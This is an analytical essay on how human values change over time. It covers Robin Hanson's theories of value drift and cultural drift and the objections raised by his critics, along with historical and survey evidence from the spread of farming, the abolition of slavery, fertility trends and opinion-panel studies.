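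Hanson also argued that people don't know which of their goals are fundamental, such as whether they want profits in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make profits. Grace agreed, but still thought she could recognise some losses. For her, a world in which a number in a ledger grew and nobody enjoyed anything would lack what she cared about, even if its inhabitants behaved much as people do now. If she is right, records of behaviour could fail to show the change that matters most to her.

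### Whether anyone chose the changes

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports the claim that nobody chose most past change. He noted that no one in the past ten thousand years decided that farming would replace foraging or that slavery would become common. He thought the same of the transition to the modern world, which hardly anyone understood at the time. He wrote that as long as competition is strong or there is a lot of random drift, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future". He allowed for exceptions such as the early Christians, who had a lasting influence.

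Garfinkel did not accept Hanson's wider thesis, though. He doubted that value drift has been an important cause of long-run social change. The economy changed, and to a significant degree people's values followed. People did not, for example, take up farming because they had become less egalitarian or more willing to tolerate disease. He estimated that if technology and the economy had stood still, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did.

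Another participant pointed out that vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in southern China for centuries, although the climate and crops are similar. Garfinkel agreed that such differences matter and can last, and added that Europe has been mainly Christian and the Middle East mainly Muslim for more than a thousand years. But he expected technology to matter more over longer periods, because it favours some kinds of society over others. If selection became much weaker, random drift might matter more by comparison.

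Garfinkel's view, like Hanson's, implies that values change without being chosen, but it leads to a different forecast. If values mostly follow technology, they should keep changing as long as technology does and slow down when it reaches its limits. Hanson predicted such limits in 2009. Garfinkel called his estimate an intuition, and it would be hard to test because history has no long period in which values changed freely while technology did not change.

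"Unchosen" needs some qualification, because people do fight for changes in values. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, an interview about cultural drift, Hanson acknowledged that a change in values usually ends a struggle between factions. The winners celebrate and have stories about why everyone should be pleased, but he questioned how far anyone should trust those stories. The winners did choose the change in one sense, but they may have won more because of their numbers, wealth or allies than because of their arguments. In a 2023 conversation with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, which Lantz also paraphrased, Hanson claimed that argument is a fairly weak source of value change and that people mostly go along as the world changes around them. Mowshowitz replied that this wasn't true of him.

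People might have endorsed a change even though nobody chose it. Mowshowitz thought that an average ancient Greek brought to the present would approve of a good deal once the shock passed, and would accept the end of slavery on reflection. Hanson listed things that would instead appal such a visitor, including the neglect of gods, elders and family lineages, and the importance people give to romance. Mowshowitz suspected that many of the old norms had served a practical purpose. Someone who worshipped Apollo for the benefits, for example, might stop without regret on learning that there were none. Hanson replied that most people did not see their attitudes to marriage, children, war and death as practical in this way.

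In the essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be after reflection. On one traditional view, Aristotle would agree that slavery is wrong if someone explained why, so preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Nobody can test this on Aristotle, but Hanson's argument requires that the visitor would still be horrified after hearing the explanation. Otherwise, history could have produced the values that people would have reached by reflecting, even though reflection did little to cause the change.

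### Limits and brakes

In 2018 Hanson saw no obvious limit to the values human culture could produce, and he expected genetic engineering to extend the range. Garfinkel thought that human values would "certainly not" drift arbitrarily far without new technology, because human biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values. Their positions are closer than they look, because a biological limit lasts only while biology stays the same, and both expected technology to make large differences. They disagreed more about the near future. Garfinkel thought it natural to worry most about AI systems without these biases, while Hanson thought that human descendants could drift just as badly.

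Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed Hanson's 2018 post in its comments, partly over whether people with enough information and time to reflect would come to want similar things. Another reader objected that values depend on more than information. People may want different things when they are rich or poor, angry or calm, and it's unclear which of these conditions would reveal their true values. Hanson asked why anyone should worry less about new humans with new values than about new AIs with new values, given that most human value drift happens as new people replace old ones. Someone who agrees with Christiano can accept that most drift happens this way and still hold that new humans begin with much the same nature as old ones.

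Hanson mentioned inertia as something that might stop the process, but did not expect it to be enough. A later post, *Old Folks See Culture Change*, adds a reason why drift doesn't correct itself. Further experience and thought can correct a false belief or a bad habit, but someone whose deep values have changed will not want to change them back. That seems right for an individual whose values change completely. In a society, however, some people usually keep the old values, and they may win converts or have more children.

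Hanson could imagine slowing this change deliberately, for example through a world government able to hold back competition and shifts in power. In 2018 he considered that "too hard and dangerous for now", though he said he could understand people who disagreed. When Grace suggested merely delaying change to gain more control over it, he doubted this would make a difference in the long run.

### From distant values to bad ones

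Hanson concluded in 2018 that you should expect the long-term future to be very wrong if the worth you place on other people's values falls quickly enough as those values become more distant from yours. If it falls slowly, or if you discount the future heavily, drift may not trouble you much. For Mowshowitz, the worth of other humans' values seemed to fall slowly. He told Hanson that he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC. He attributed this to specific features of biological humans, so he would not extend it to every possible successor.

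Hanson was willing to accept a great deal of drift. He told Grace that he feared a civilisation too afraid of change to leave the solar system, and preferred one that expanded among the stars, even though its people would be very strange by our standards. He also thought it unfair to stop descendants from choosing what to become. A commenter on Grace's post objected that the fact that human values can change is no argument against the values one holds now. The objection is sound, but it does not refute Hanson's forecast, because values worth defending may still be likely to be replaced.

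Hanson and Mowshowitz agreed that most people would at first be repelled by the world of a billion years from now. Hanson suggested that, given enough time, they might adapt to most strange futures and come to approve of them. Their approval would be weak evidence that those futures were good, since adapting might itself change the values they judge by. Carlsmith makes a similar point about our gratitude that the Greeks did not fix our values. Almost any beings, even ones who wanted to maximise suffering, would be glad that nobody had given them different values.

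## Hanson's claim that modern culture is drifting into maladaptation

Until about 2023, Hanson mostly argued that selection determines what people come to value. Since then he has argued that selection on shared norms has become too weak, so norms are moving away from the ones that keep a culture going. He calls this cultural drift. The two views are consistent if the weakness is temporary and other cultures eventually replace those with maladaptive norms.

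Hanson came to this theory through birth rates. In an interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he said he had noticed that standard models of economic growth imply that innovation stops if population keeps falling. He looked for the causes of low fertility, found about half a dozen cultural trends that all pushed fertility down, and wondered why so many would go wrong together. He published an answer, the essay *Beware Cultural Drift*, in the magazine Quillette in April 2024. His index, *My Culture Posts*, lists two posts on culture from 2018, three from late 2023 and 44 from 2024. *Our Big Oops* (2025) briefly states the whole theory.

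### Four conditions for adaptive culture

Hanson pictures possible cultures as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Cultures in one region grow and split, while cultures outside it shrink and disappear. This adaptive region moves as technology and other conditions change, and cultures also move for internal reasons. Selection can keep some cultures inside the region if there are many cultures, if leaving the region does a culture serious harm, if the region moves slowly, and if cultures don't drift much. Hanson thinks all four conditions were good three centuries ago and have since become much worse.

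| Condition | Around 1700 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, dominated by one worldwide elite culture |
| Selection pressure | Frequent war, famine and pandemics among people near subsistence | Wealth, health and peace, with birth rates as the main remaining pressure |
| Change in surroundings | World population doubles about every 1,000 years | World economy doubles in less than 20 years |
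| Change from within | People try to keep their customs as they are | Activists and youth movements try to change norms |

An example shows why variety matters. Suppose a new technology makes some unusual marriage norm necessary for survival, and each culture has a one in 1,000 chance of already having it. Among 200,000 cultures, about 200 would have the norm and could replace the rest. Among 200 nations, the chance that at least one has it is about 18%, and for a single world culture the chance is 0.1%.

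Hanson's figure for 1700 is plausible as a count of villages, since he puts a peasant culture at about a thousand people and the world then had roughly 600 million. But the number of cultures evolving independently was probably far smaller, because neighbouring villages often shared a religion and much of their family law.

Hanson's claim about today is harder to check. He says ambitious young people everywhere now take care to show that they would fit into any international organisation. When the interviewer pointed out that religious and conservative people still have more children than others, Hanson replied that two cultures, or even ten, are very few compared with hundreds of thousands. He thinks the differences people celebrate, such as food, clothes and holidays, hardly affect which groups survive.

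Some of Hanson's readers think this uniformity has already peaked, because China has risen and the internet is splitting into separate communities. Another reader noted that Catholic Europe also had a fairly uniform elite until printing and Protestantism broke it up. Hanson considers recent differences much shallower than old ones. When the interviewer asked about an index of cultural variety, he said the hard part would be deciding how to weight each difference. Without such an index, the claim of "orders of magnitude less variety" is an impression, though probably correct for languages and local law.

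The speed of change alone might make norms maladaptive. The New Guinea estimates suggest that selection between groups takes about a thousand years to make a favoured institution common. That is close to Hanson's doubling time for the world economy before 1700, but today's economy doubles every 20 years. If the estimates are right, even hundreds of thousands of warring cultures could not keep their norms adapted to such fast growth. The estimates also make it doubtful that peasant norms suited their circumstances as well as Hanson supposes.

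### Norms that nobody can change alone

Hanson thinks technology and business practice are improving at record rates, because a firm can try a new production method and other firms will copy it if it is profitable. He worries about norms that a society makes everyone follow, since nobody can try an alternative alone. His example is organ sales, which only Iran permits. Unless Iran does so well that other countries imitate it, they will not learn whether they would have benefited from allowing sales.

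In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), Hanson worries most about norms that change quickly and that people copy wholesale and enforce on one another. Someone who wants to catch more fish can see who catches the most and copy how they fish. But people can seldom tell which habits led to a successful life, so they copy nearly all the habits of successful people, including norms that are hard to test. These norms would do little harm if they stayed the same and still suited new conditions, because earlier selection had tested them.

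He supports this with comparisons to biology and business. Members of a species must share certain features to breed, so those features can evolve only when some species outlast others. He says that more of today's life came from fragmented habitats such as reefs and rainforests, where many small species compete, than from large continuous ones, and that fragmented industries likewise innovate more than those with a few big firms. On The Jim Rutt Show, he added that most innovation in an industry comes from good companies replacing bad ones. Managers can fire almost anyone and stand to make a fortune by fixing a company's culture, but they usually fail. Rutt, who has led two corporate turnarounds, guessed that about a third succeed.

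Firms are a useful comparison because they die often enough to study. But societies can borrow each other's norms, while species mostly cannot borrow each other's defining features. The interviewer noted that even in business, a finance department may learn more from other companies' finance departments than from its own company's engineers. The more easily norms cross borders, the less often a society has to die out for a better norm to replace its own. Borrowing helps only if people can recognise the better norm, and Hanson doubts that they can.

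### Random wandering and a return to forager habits

Hanson told Rutt that drift is any change that neither results from selection nor follows an evolved programme, such as a built-in human response to crowding or wealth. He admitted that he could say little about any single change in norms, but guessed that a thousand of them together would be harmful.

By 2025 Hanson described two forms of drift. Norms may wander at random away from ones that used to be adaptive, or people may return to a human nature that cultural selection had moved them away from. He suggests that culture once trained people out of laziness, selfishness and living for the present, and that farming societies needed habits that foragers did not. He thinks that as this pressure relaxes, people become more like foragers. They travel more, have more leisure, and favour democracy and promiscuity. They also have less war, dominance,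 self-control, work and religion, and fewer children.

Several readers objected that "drift" is the wrong word for a return to human nature, because such a return has a direction and drift in evolutionary biology is random. Mathematicians, however, use "drift term" for a steady push. One reader thought Hanson was describing selection at two levels, in which behaviour that benefits individuals spreads even though it harms the group. Hanson told the interviewer that "drift" was a tentative term and that he was looking for a better one.

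The forecast depends on whether culture is drifting randomly or returning to forager habits. Unlike a random walk, a return should slow down as people get closer to those habits. It could also explain why so many separate countries have moved towards smaller families, though another common cause could too. But if there is only one elite culture, as Hanson claims, even a random change in it could spread everywhere, so comparing countries may not settle the question.

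A third explanation is that people are adjusting sensibly to new conditions. Richer people can afford more leisure, and contraception removes one of the reasons for strict norms about chastity. On this view, many of the old norms might return if people became poor again.

In 2024 Hanson wrote that when he published his dream-time essay in 2009, he had noticed the loss of variety and selection pressure, but had missed the faster change within cultures and let the subject of delusions distract him. Because he was comparing the present with the distant past and future, he had not thought much about how maladaptation would develop within the present era. He also had not considered how painful it might be to restore selection. In the 2009 essay, wealth cushions people's mistakes until growth runs into physical limits. In the newer theory, the mistakes accumulate, and civilisation may decline long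 before it reaches those limits.

### How much reason drives the change

Rapid change would be less worrying if people had good reasons for it. Hanson doubts that they do, mainly because of the order in which human abilities evolved. He reads researchers on cultural evolution as agreeing that copying came first and that people acquired powerful reasoning later, as one of many skills built up through culture. He finds it implausible that this new skill then took precedence over copying everywhere, and thinks it more likely that people came to rely on reasoning where it worked well and kept copying elsewhere. Because shared norms are especially hard to judge, he expects that people still adopt them by copying. He adds that people often use reasons to justify decisions they reached in other ways.

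This argument is speculative, and people can use a skill for things it didn't evolve for, such as algebra or writing constitutions. Hanson also conflates whether reasons change norms with whether the new norms are adaptive. A couple who decide to have one child so that they can give more to charity may have reasoned well, but they will still leave fewer descendants. If sound moral argument had produced most modern norms, those norms could be just as maladaptive as ones that changed at random. Falling birth rates therefore can't show that reason has had little influence.

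Hanson attributes changes in norms to cultural elites and youth movements. Around 1900, he says, elites began to seek out change instead of resisting it. High schools and colleges then brought young people together in movements that tried to reform society, and he thinks these movements pay little attention to what is adaptive. In his own surveys, the young won at least three quarters of conflicts between young and old. But the young outlive the old, so they would probably win many such conflicts even if they persuaded nobody.

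Some readers think Hanson overlooks the most important kind of selection, in which ideas compete for people's attention and spread because they are appealing or fit with what people already believe. One reader pointed out that slavery declined without many people dying. (The American Civil War, which killed more than 600,000, is a large exception.) Hanson replied that fitting with other beliefs is a much weaker test for values than for other ideas.

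The readers are right that competition between norms can be intense even when hardly any societies die. But this competition doesn't ensure that the winning norms are adaptive, because a norm can be appealing and still shrink the group that adopts it, as celibacy did among the Shakers. More competition for attention could even make norms maladaptive faster. Still, the existence of competition between norms weakens Hanson's description of the change as unselected.

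### Low fertility as evidence

Hanson's best evidence is that people are having too few children to replace themselves. Kearney and Levine (2025) report in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* that fertility is below replacement in nearly all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In South Korea, Singapore and China, it is at or below one child per woman. They attribute the decline to "shifting priorities", as changing norms about work, parenting, gender roles and leisure have made parenthood less central to adult life. This supports Hanson's view that cultural trends are the immediate cause of low fertility, but it doesn't show whether weak selection allowed those trends to develop.

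Costs may matter as much as norms. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) presents research with Patrick Norrick on the worldwide fall in fertility, which has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries. They estimate that modernity is responsible because it makes childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive. A reader of *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* similarly argued that women now earn more in paid work, children are worth less to the household economy, and fewer children die. The reader doubted that Japan had reduced its birth rate to copy Western values.

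If costs are the main cause, fertility might have fallen about as far in a world with a hundred thousand separate cultures. The two explanations overlap, since norms affect what children cost. Hanson's examples are the expectations that parents will give each child a lot of attention and that people will start families later. But family size is an odd example of something individuals can't vary. American couples are allowed to have six children, and Amish couples typically do.

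Hanson finds it plausible that drift also explains rising mental illness and drug addiction, overly complex law, and excessive regulation and spending on education and medicine. These may all be bad, but to call them maladaptive he would have to show that they make societies smaller or less influential, and he has not done so. One reader of *Our Big Oops* said the post had established only that the idea was worth considering. That seems fair for norms in general, since falling fertility is the only clearly maladaptive trend Hanson has identified.

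### Three centuries of doubling

Low average fertility might not last, because some groups still have large families. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson projects that groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) would dominate the world within a few centuries if they kept doubling every 20 years. After 300 years, or 15 doublings, the 421,200 Amish would become 13.8 billion. If they doubled every 28 years, which is closer to their latest annual growth, they would reach only about 700 million in that time.

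Hanson compares this to the rise of Christianity in the Roman Empire. Three centuries of doubling every 20 years would have turned 1,000 believers into 33 million. But early Christians relied heavily on converts, whereas Amish growth depends on how many children Amish families have and how many of those children stay.

To see how much these two numbers matter, suppose a generation lasts 30 years, so three centuries contain ten generations. Ignoring early deaths, growth per generation is again children per woman times the share who stay, divided by two.

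| Children per woman | Share who stay | Growth per generation | Amish after 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | 85% | 2.59 times | 5.8 billion |
| 6.1 | 70% | 2.14 times | 830 million |
| 6.1 | 50% | 1.53 times | 29 million |
| 4 | 85% | 1.70 times | 85 million |
| 3 | 85% | 1.28 times | 4.8 million |

The first row uses current rates. If retention fell from 85% to 70%, the final population would be about a seventh as large. If women had three children instead of six, the Amish would still be a small minority after 300 years, even with today's retention. To become more than that, they must keep their children in the community and also pass on the wish for a large family for ten generations, through whatever changes occur in land prices, schooling and work. Cheap farmland and rural isolation would be scarce if there were billions of Amish.

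Hanson's own examples give some reason for doubt. In 2009 he named Mormons among the fast-growing groups, but in the later interview he said he no longer lists them with the Amish and Haredim, because Mormon leaders decided to integrate with the wider society. Commenters on another post expected a similar change among the Amish, with liberal offshoots becoming the majority.

The interviewer also argued that low-fertility societies can survive for a long time by drawing people from high-fertility ones, as European cities once did with migrants. Hanson replied that this works only while there is a large, attractive civilisation for people to join. Once it has shrunk, people who leave the Amish may not rebuild anything like it.

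The rates in the first row suggest that it might not shrink as far as he fears. Suppose the other 8.3 billion people had 1.5 children per woman, and everyone who left the Amish did the same. The non-Amish population would fall for about 240 years, to roughly one billion, about the world's population in 1800. It would then start growing again because so many people would be leaving the Amish. After 300 years it would be a minority of about 1.9 billion. But Hanson is right that birth rates alone can't guarantee that these people would still value open inquiry or democracy.

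Hanson told a sceptical reader that he had called the projection "straightforward" to acknowledge that it was naive. He thinks it is more likely than any other specific scenario, but not very likely. If the Amish or Haredim did come to dominate, he expects they would eventually trade more, grow rich, form a monoculture and drift, until another fertile group replaced them in turn. Values would keep changing as long as this cycle lasted, because strong and weak selection would alternate.

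### How bad a decline would be

Hanson's gloomier predictions depend on innovation slowing as population falls. The interviewer's follow-up essay, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, calls this the weakest part of the argument. Hanson relies on models by the economist Charles Jones, who wrote that his results "are not a forecast". Boyd thinks modern scientific institutions have made innovation less dependent on population than it was in villages. He would worry more about a world of 100,000 people than one of several billion. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

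Hanson accepts that cheap enough human-level AI could replace the missing people and keep the economy growing, but in an interview he doubted it would arrive within the 50 to 100 years before innovation runs down. The interviewer found this pessimistic, and Hanson's doubt has become harder to defend as AI has improved. But AI could keep innovation going without making anyone's norms more adaptive.

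Even if Hanson is right about the decline, it isn't obvious who should consider it a problem. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to a talk he gave in 2024, points out that if the Amish replace a less fertile culture, selection is working as it should. Hanson replied that people who like their culture should want to keep what its successors would discard, just as Romans who liked theirs should have wanted to prevent its replacement by a Christian one. He added that the fall of such a global culture would probably be widely destructive. His first reason can persuade only people who share the values at risk, and an Amish farmer might accept the whole forecast and welcome the result.

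## Evidence on what has moved human values

Selection, changed circumstances, random drift and argument leave different traces in good historical records. If selection spread a value, the people who held it should have left more descendants, taken more land or attracted more imitators than their rivals. If changed circumstances were the cause, they should have come before the change in values, and separate peoples in similar circumstances should have developed similar values, whereas random drift would have made their values diverge. Argument is the most likely cause when people change their minds soon after hearing a case, even against their own interests, and when well-supported positions spread faster than poorly supported ones. Historians rarely have all this information, and most large changes had several causes.

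### The spread of farming

Nearly everyone lived by foraging until about 12,000 years ago, and nearly everyone now depends on farming. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* attributes this change to competition. The paper introduces the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, and farming is its main historical example. Farmers got more food from the same land, so they had larger populations and tended to win when they fought foragers over territory. Over thousands of years, the foragers moved away, died or took up farming.

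Early farmers were worse nourished than foragers and had more disease. Jared Diamond, who popularised this evidence, called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

Even a small advantage in population growth would have been enough for farmers to outnumber foragers eventually. If farmers' numbers grew 0.5% a year faster than foragers', farmers would go from 1% of a region's people to half in about 900 years. Poor health is compatible with this, because a population can grow while its members are short and sickly if enough of their children survive. But it doesn't prove that farmers replaced foragers. People may have taken up farming one convenient step at a time, and found they could not go back once there were too many of them for foraging to feed.

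Ancient DNA helps show whether farmers replaced foragers or foragers took up farming, and the answer varies by region. In most of Europe, the first farmers descended mainly from migrants from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey. European farmers had little local forager ancestry at first and more in later millennia. Farming therefore spread through Europe mostly by migration. In the Near East, the early farmers of Anatolia, the Levant and the Zagros mountains were genetically distinct from one another, and each group descended largely from local foragers. These groups therefore seem to have copied farming from one another or developed it separately.

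Genetic evidence can't show what anyone valued. If farmers brought a greater acceptance of rank and property to Europe, those values spread by selection, whatever first produced them. In the Near East, people's way of life probably changed before their values did, which fits Garfinkel's view that values followed the economy. But competition may have played a part even where foragers converted to farming, since some did so because they would otherwise have lost their land.

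Farming may also have affected values differently in different places. *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation* (Galor, 2026) suggests that the pressures of making a living favoured, in only some settled societies, traits that complement cooperation, and that conflict and social stratification later produced large-scale cooperation where those traits already existed.

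### Energy sources and values

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris described a more regular pattern in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). In his account, foragers mostly favour equality and tolerate considerable violence. Farmers accept steep hierarchies of kings, masters and husbands, and tolerate less violence. People in fossil-fuel societies object to most kinds of hierarchy and tolerate very little violence. Morris thought these differences are explained by how a society captures energy, and summed up the idea as "each age gets the thought it needs".

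His mechanism combines changed circumstances with selection. A farming society that could organise labour on a large scale, usually through rank and compulsion, would outcompete one that kept foragers' suspicion of chiefs. An industrial economy does better with workers who can change jobs and customers who can afford its goods, so hierarchy becomes a disadvantage. People constantly experiment with values, and competition determines which experiments last.

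The evidence is better for farming than for fossil fuels. People took up farming independently in the Near East, China, Mexico and the Andes, among other places, and kings and strict social ranks later appeared in all four, which random drift would be unlikely to produce. The New Guinea highlands fit this pattern less well, because people farmed there for thousands of years without kings or states. The shift to fossil fuels happened only once. Britain industrialised first, and other countries copied it or came under pressure from countries that had already industrialised, so nobody can tell whether coal favours equality or whether British and American political ideas spread along with industry. Some of those ideas were also older than the energy source that supposedly required them. The American revolutionaries who declared all men equal in 1776 lived in a farming society.

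The book includes replies from a classicist, a historian of China, a novelist and the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who distinguished the values that people in a society happen to hold from what is really valuable. She doubted that people could go on holding their values if they believed that these were merely what their energy source required. She also suggested that people may have some natural tendency to value one another properly, which social forces can distort. On that view, the hierarchies of farming societies distorted this tendency for a long time, and modern equality is a partial recovery. Morris's broad comparison of three kinds of society can't easily rule out this rival explanation for the same pattern.

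The classicist Richard Seaford objected that Morris's slogan is itself ideology. A ruling class benefits when people think its ideas are the ones the age needs. Slaves and peasants may have disliked hierarchy all along but left few records of it. If so, part of the change Morris describes was in whose values prevailed, and what most people wanted changed less. Jonathan Spence, a historian of China, doubted that such large categories capture what life in past societies was like.

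### The abolition of slavery

Slavery was legal in most farming societies for thousands of years, and few people called for its abolition. In 1787 a small, mostly Quaker committee in London began a national campaign against the slave trade. By 1792 about 390,000 people had signed petitions to Parliament. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the British Empire. The owners received £20 million in compensation, about 40% of a year's government spending, and the people they had enslaved received nothing. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that Britain's campaign to suppress the Atlantic trade cost it nearly 2% of national income a year for 60 years.

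The British campaign against slavery is the strongest historical case for argument as a cause of value change. Quakers were a tiny minority whose numbers in Britain were falling, so births can't explain the spread of their opposition to slavery. Most of the petitioners had nothing to gain from abolition, and taxpayers and sugar buyers stood to lose money.

Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies were in decline, British industrialists no longer needed them, and moral objections succeeded once slavery was no longer profitable. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. If so, economic decline can't have caused the ban. Economic change may have helped in other ways, for example by creating towns full of literate people who did not depend on slavery and could organise a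 petition. But the Dutch, who also had a commercial economy and literate towns, had no comparable mass movement and kept slavery in their Caribbean colonies until 1863.

Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) gives more weight to contingency. People had criticised slavery for generations without organising against it. Brown argues that the American Revolution changed this, because losing the colonies made Britons anxious about their country's moral standing, and opposing the slave trade became a way to restore it. If he is right, the arguments were available long before they had much effect, and a political accident led people to act on them. The arguments were still necessary, since the accident could only help a case that already existed.

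Force also did much to end slavery. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, enslaved people began a revolt in 1791 and won their freedom. Britain pressed other governments to sign treaties against the slave trade, and Brazil effectively ended its slave imports in the early 1850s, after British warships had entered its harbours. Opposition to slavery therefore spread partly because the strongest naval power had adopted it. This counts as selection because the people who held the value had unusual influence, but Britain had not become powerful by opposing slavery. If another country had had the strongest navy, the same process might have spread a different view.

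Dating changes in moral sentiment more precisely could help separate these causes. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) analyses word use in historical texts to estimate how moral sentiment towards slavery and democracy changed. If sentiment in a country turned against slavery while profits there were rising, economic decline would be an unlikely cause. But texts over-represent people who wrote and published, and dating cannot show whether an industrial world without the London committee would have abolished slavery anyway.

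### Whether adults change their minds

Surveys give better evidence for recent decades. In the 1972 General Social Survey, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, so few did that the survey dropped the question. Either many adults had changed their minds, or people who opposed such marriages had died and younger people with other views had taken their place.

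Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested which process is more common. They used panels in which the survey put the same questions to the same people three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. If people update their views, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does, because it includes whatever they have learned since. If people have settled views and merely wobble around them, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. The model is

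expected third answer = α + β[φ × (second answer) + (1 − φ) × (first answer)].

Here α is a constant and β measures how predictable people are overall. The important number is φ, which is 0.5 if views are settled and approaches 1 if changes last.

Kiley and Vaisey examined 183 items on attitudes and behaviour. They found no evidence of lasting change for 75 of them, about 40%, and most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6. One question asked whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about 129 people would have kept the new answer by chance at the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, under 1% of the sample, showed lasting change. The number may be closer to 37, still under 2% of the sample, because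 147 people would keep the new answer if all 37 lasting converts and half of the other 220 did.

Gay rights were an exception. All six items on the subject showed lasting change, during years when Barack Obama and other leading politicians came out in favour of gay marriage. Support for legal marijuana also grew quickly, but mostly through generational replacement. On some other questions, such as whether people can be trusted, only respondents aged 30 or under showed lasting change.

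Structural equation models, which separate stable attitudes from noise differently, have since supported this picture even more strongly for more than 500 questions from the same survey. But a settled answer need not be a conviction, because some people may have no firm opinion and improvise around the same average each time. Kiley's dissertation, *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, examines this possibility with 544 items from 10 panel surveys.

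The method cannot detect a shift in which everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, because the constant α, not φ, would absorb it. And if only 1% of adults changed their minds every two years, all in one direction, opinion would still move by 10 points in 20 years. So the results show that most adults rarely change their views for good, but persuasion could still matter a good deal over a lifetime.

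### Replacement without selection

Generational replacement, in which people die and others take their place, is selection only if some values leave more successors than others. Death alone doesn't make it selection, because everyone dies, whatever their values.

Suppose half the parents in a town hold some view, and every couple has two children. If 70% of the children grow up to hold the view, support rises by 20 points as the parents die. Selection has contributed nothing, since holders of the view had no more children than anyone else. Now suppose couples who hold the view have three children, other couples have one, and all the children copy their parents. Support rises by 25 points through selection alone. No adult changes their mind in either case, so a pollster who interviewed only adults would see much the same thing in both.

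To tell the towns apart, one would need to know how many children people with each view had and what those children came to believe. In the United States, religious and conservative people have more children, so selection is unlikely to explain the liberal trend. The young must have come to hold different values than their parents' generation. They may have heard better arguments, copied their friends, or grown up richer and safer. Panel studies that begin at age 18 miss most of this change.

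### Which opinions gain ground

If argument matters, positions with better arguments should gain support faster. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) propose a theory of this kind in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* It builds on the finding that liberals and conservatives both accept arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty, while mainly conservatives accept arguments about purity, loyalty and authority. They predict that when people discuss a position that can be defended with arguments both groups accept, it will gain more supporters than it loses. This should happen first among liberals, and then among conservatives who talk with them.

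The researchers measure a position's advantage by asking people which kinds of argument could justify each side of an issue. If someone thinks that harm and fairness support "yes" but only liberty supports "no", the "yes" side scores two quarters minus one quarter, or 0.25. Scores range from −1 to 1. Liberals and conservatives give almost the same ratings, with a correlation of 0.92 across issues, so the scores don't simply reflect which side the raters are on.

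Strimling and co-authors first reported in 2019 that such scores predict opinion trends, based on 74 issues and 44 years of American polling. According to Stockholm University's summary, support for gay rights rose so fast because the case for same-sex marriage rests on fairness, while the case against it rests on authority and purity. Both sides have powerful arguments about banning pornography, and opinion on it moves slowly. In later ratings that used only harm and fairness, same-sex marriage scored 0.47, legal marijuana 0.19, a ban on pornography 0.00 and abortion for any reason −0.01.

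The 2022 paper repeated the test with 27 issues from a different survey, the American National Election Studies. The correlation between a position's advantage and its growth in support was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.80), so advantage accounted for about 37% of the variation in growth between issues. Liberals who discussed politics more were also more likely to hold the advantaged opinions, but there was little such difference among conservatives. For liberals, each additional standard deviation of discussion was associated with 1.13 times the odds of holding an advantaged opinion, equivalent to the difference between 60% and about 63% support. Newer data from New Zealand also fit the theory. More educated people there tend to have more liberal attitudes, and this link was stronger among liberals than among conservatives on 27 of 29 issues.

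These are correlations, and frequent talkers may differ from other people in other ways. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports more direct evidence from an experiment that gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. As the theory predicts, arguments about care and fairness could move both liberals and conservatives, and arguments about authority, loyalty and purity could move conservatives. An experiment of this size can show that arguments shift answers in the short run, but Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest that many such shifts would not last.

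A more serious doubt is what the scores measure. Raters recently judged which arguments support same-sex marriage, after decades of campaigning had taught them to think of it as a question of fairness. Americans in 1960 might have answered differently. Successful predictions of later polls reduce this worry but don't remove it, because a trend already under way could also have shaped the ratings. People may also choose their arguments after they have chosen a side. PsyPost describes research by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues, who found that people often use harm-based arguments strategically when they debate women's bodily autonomy. Such arguments can still persuade listeners, but they would not be the source of the speakers' own views.

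Even if the theory is right, the process may not count as reflection. According to the theory, arguments win when more people find them relevant, whether or not they are sound. In a society where nearly everyone cared about purity and few about fairness, the same mechanism would presumably move opinion the other way. The mechanism also depends on free discussion, as Strimling told Nautilus. Someone has to make the effective arguments, and people have to be debating the question.

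### Countries moving apart

Countries' values have not become more alike over the past 40 years, judging by the World Values Survey, although argument and rising wealth both seem to predict that they would, at least if the same arguments appeal everywhere. The survey interviewed 406,185 people in repeated rounds across 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries' average answers moved further apart on 27 of 40 questions about values, and differences grew most on tolerance and personal freedom. The standard deviation between countries on whether homosexuality is justifiable rose by 141%.

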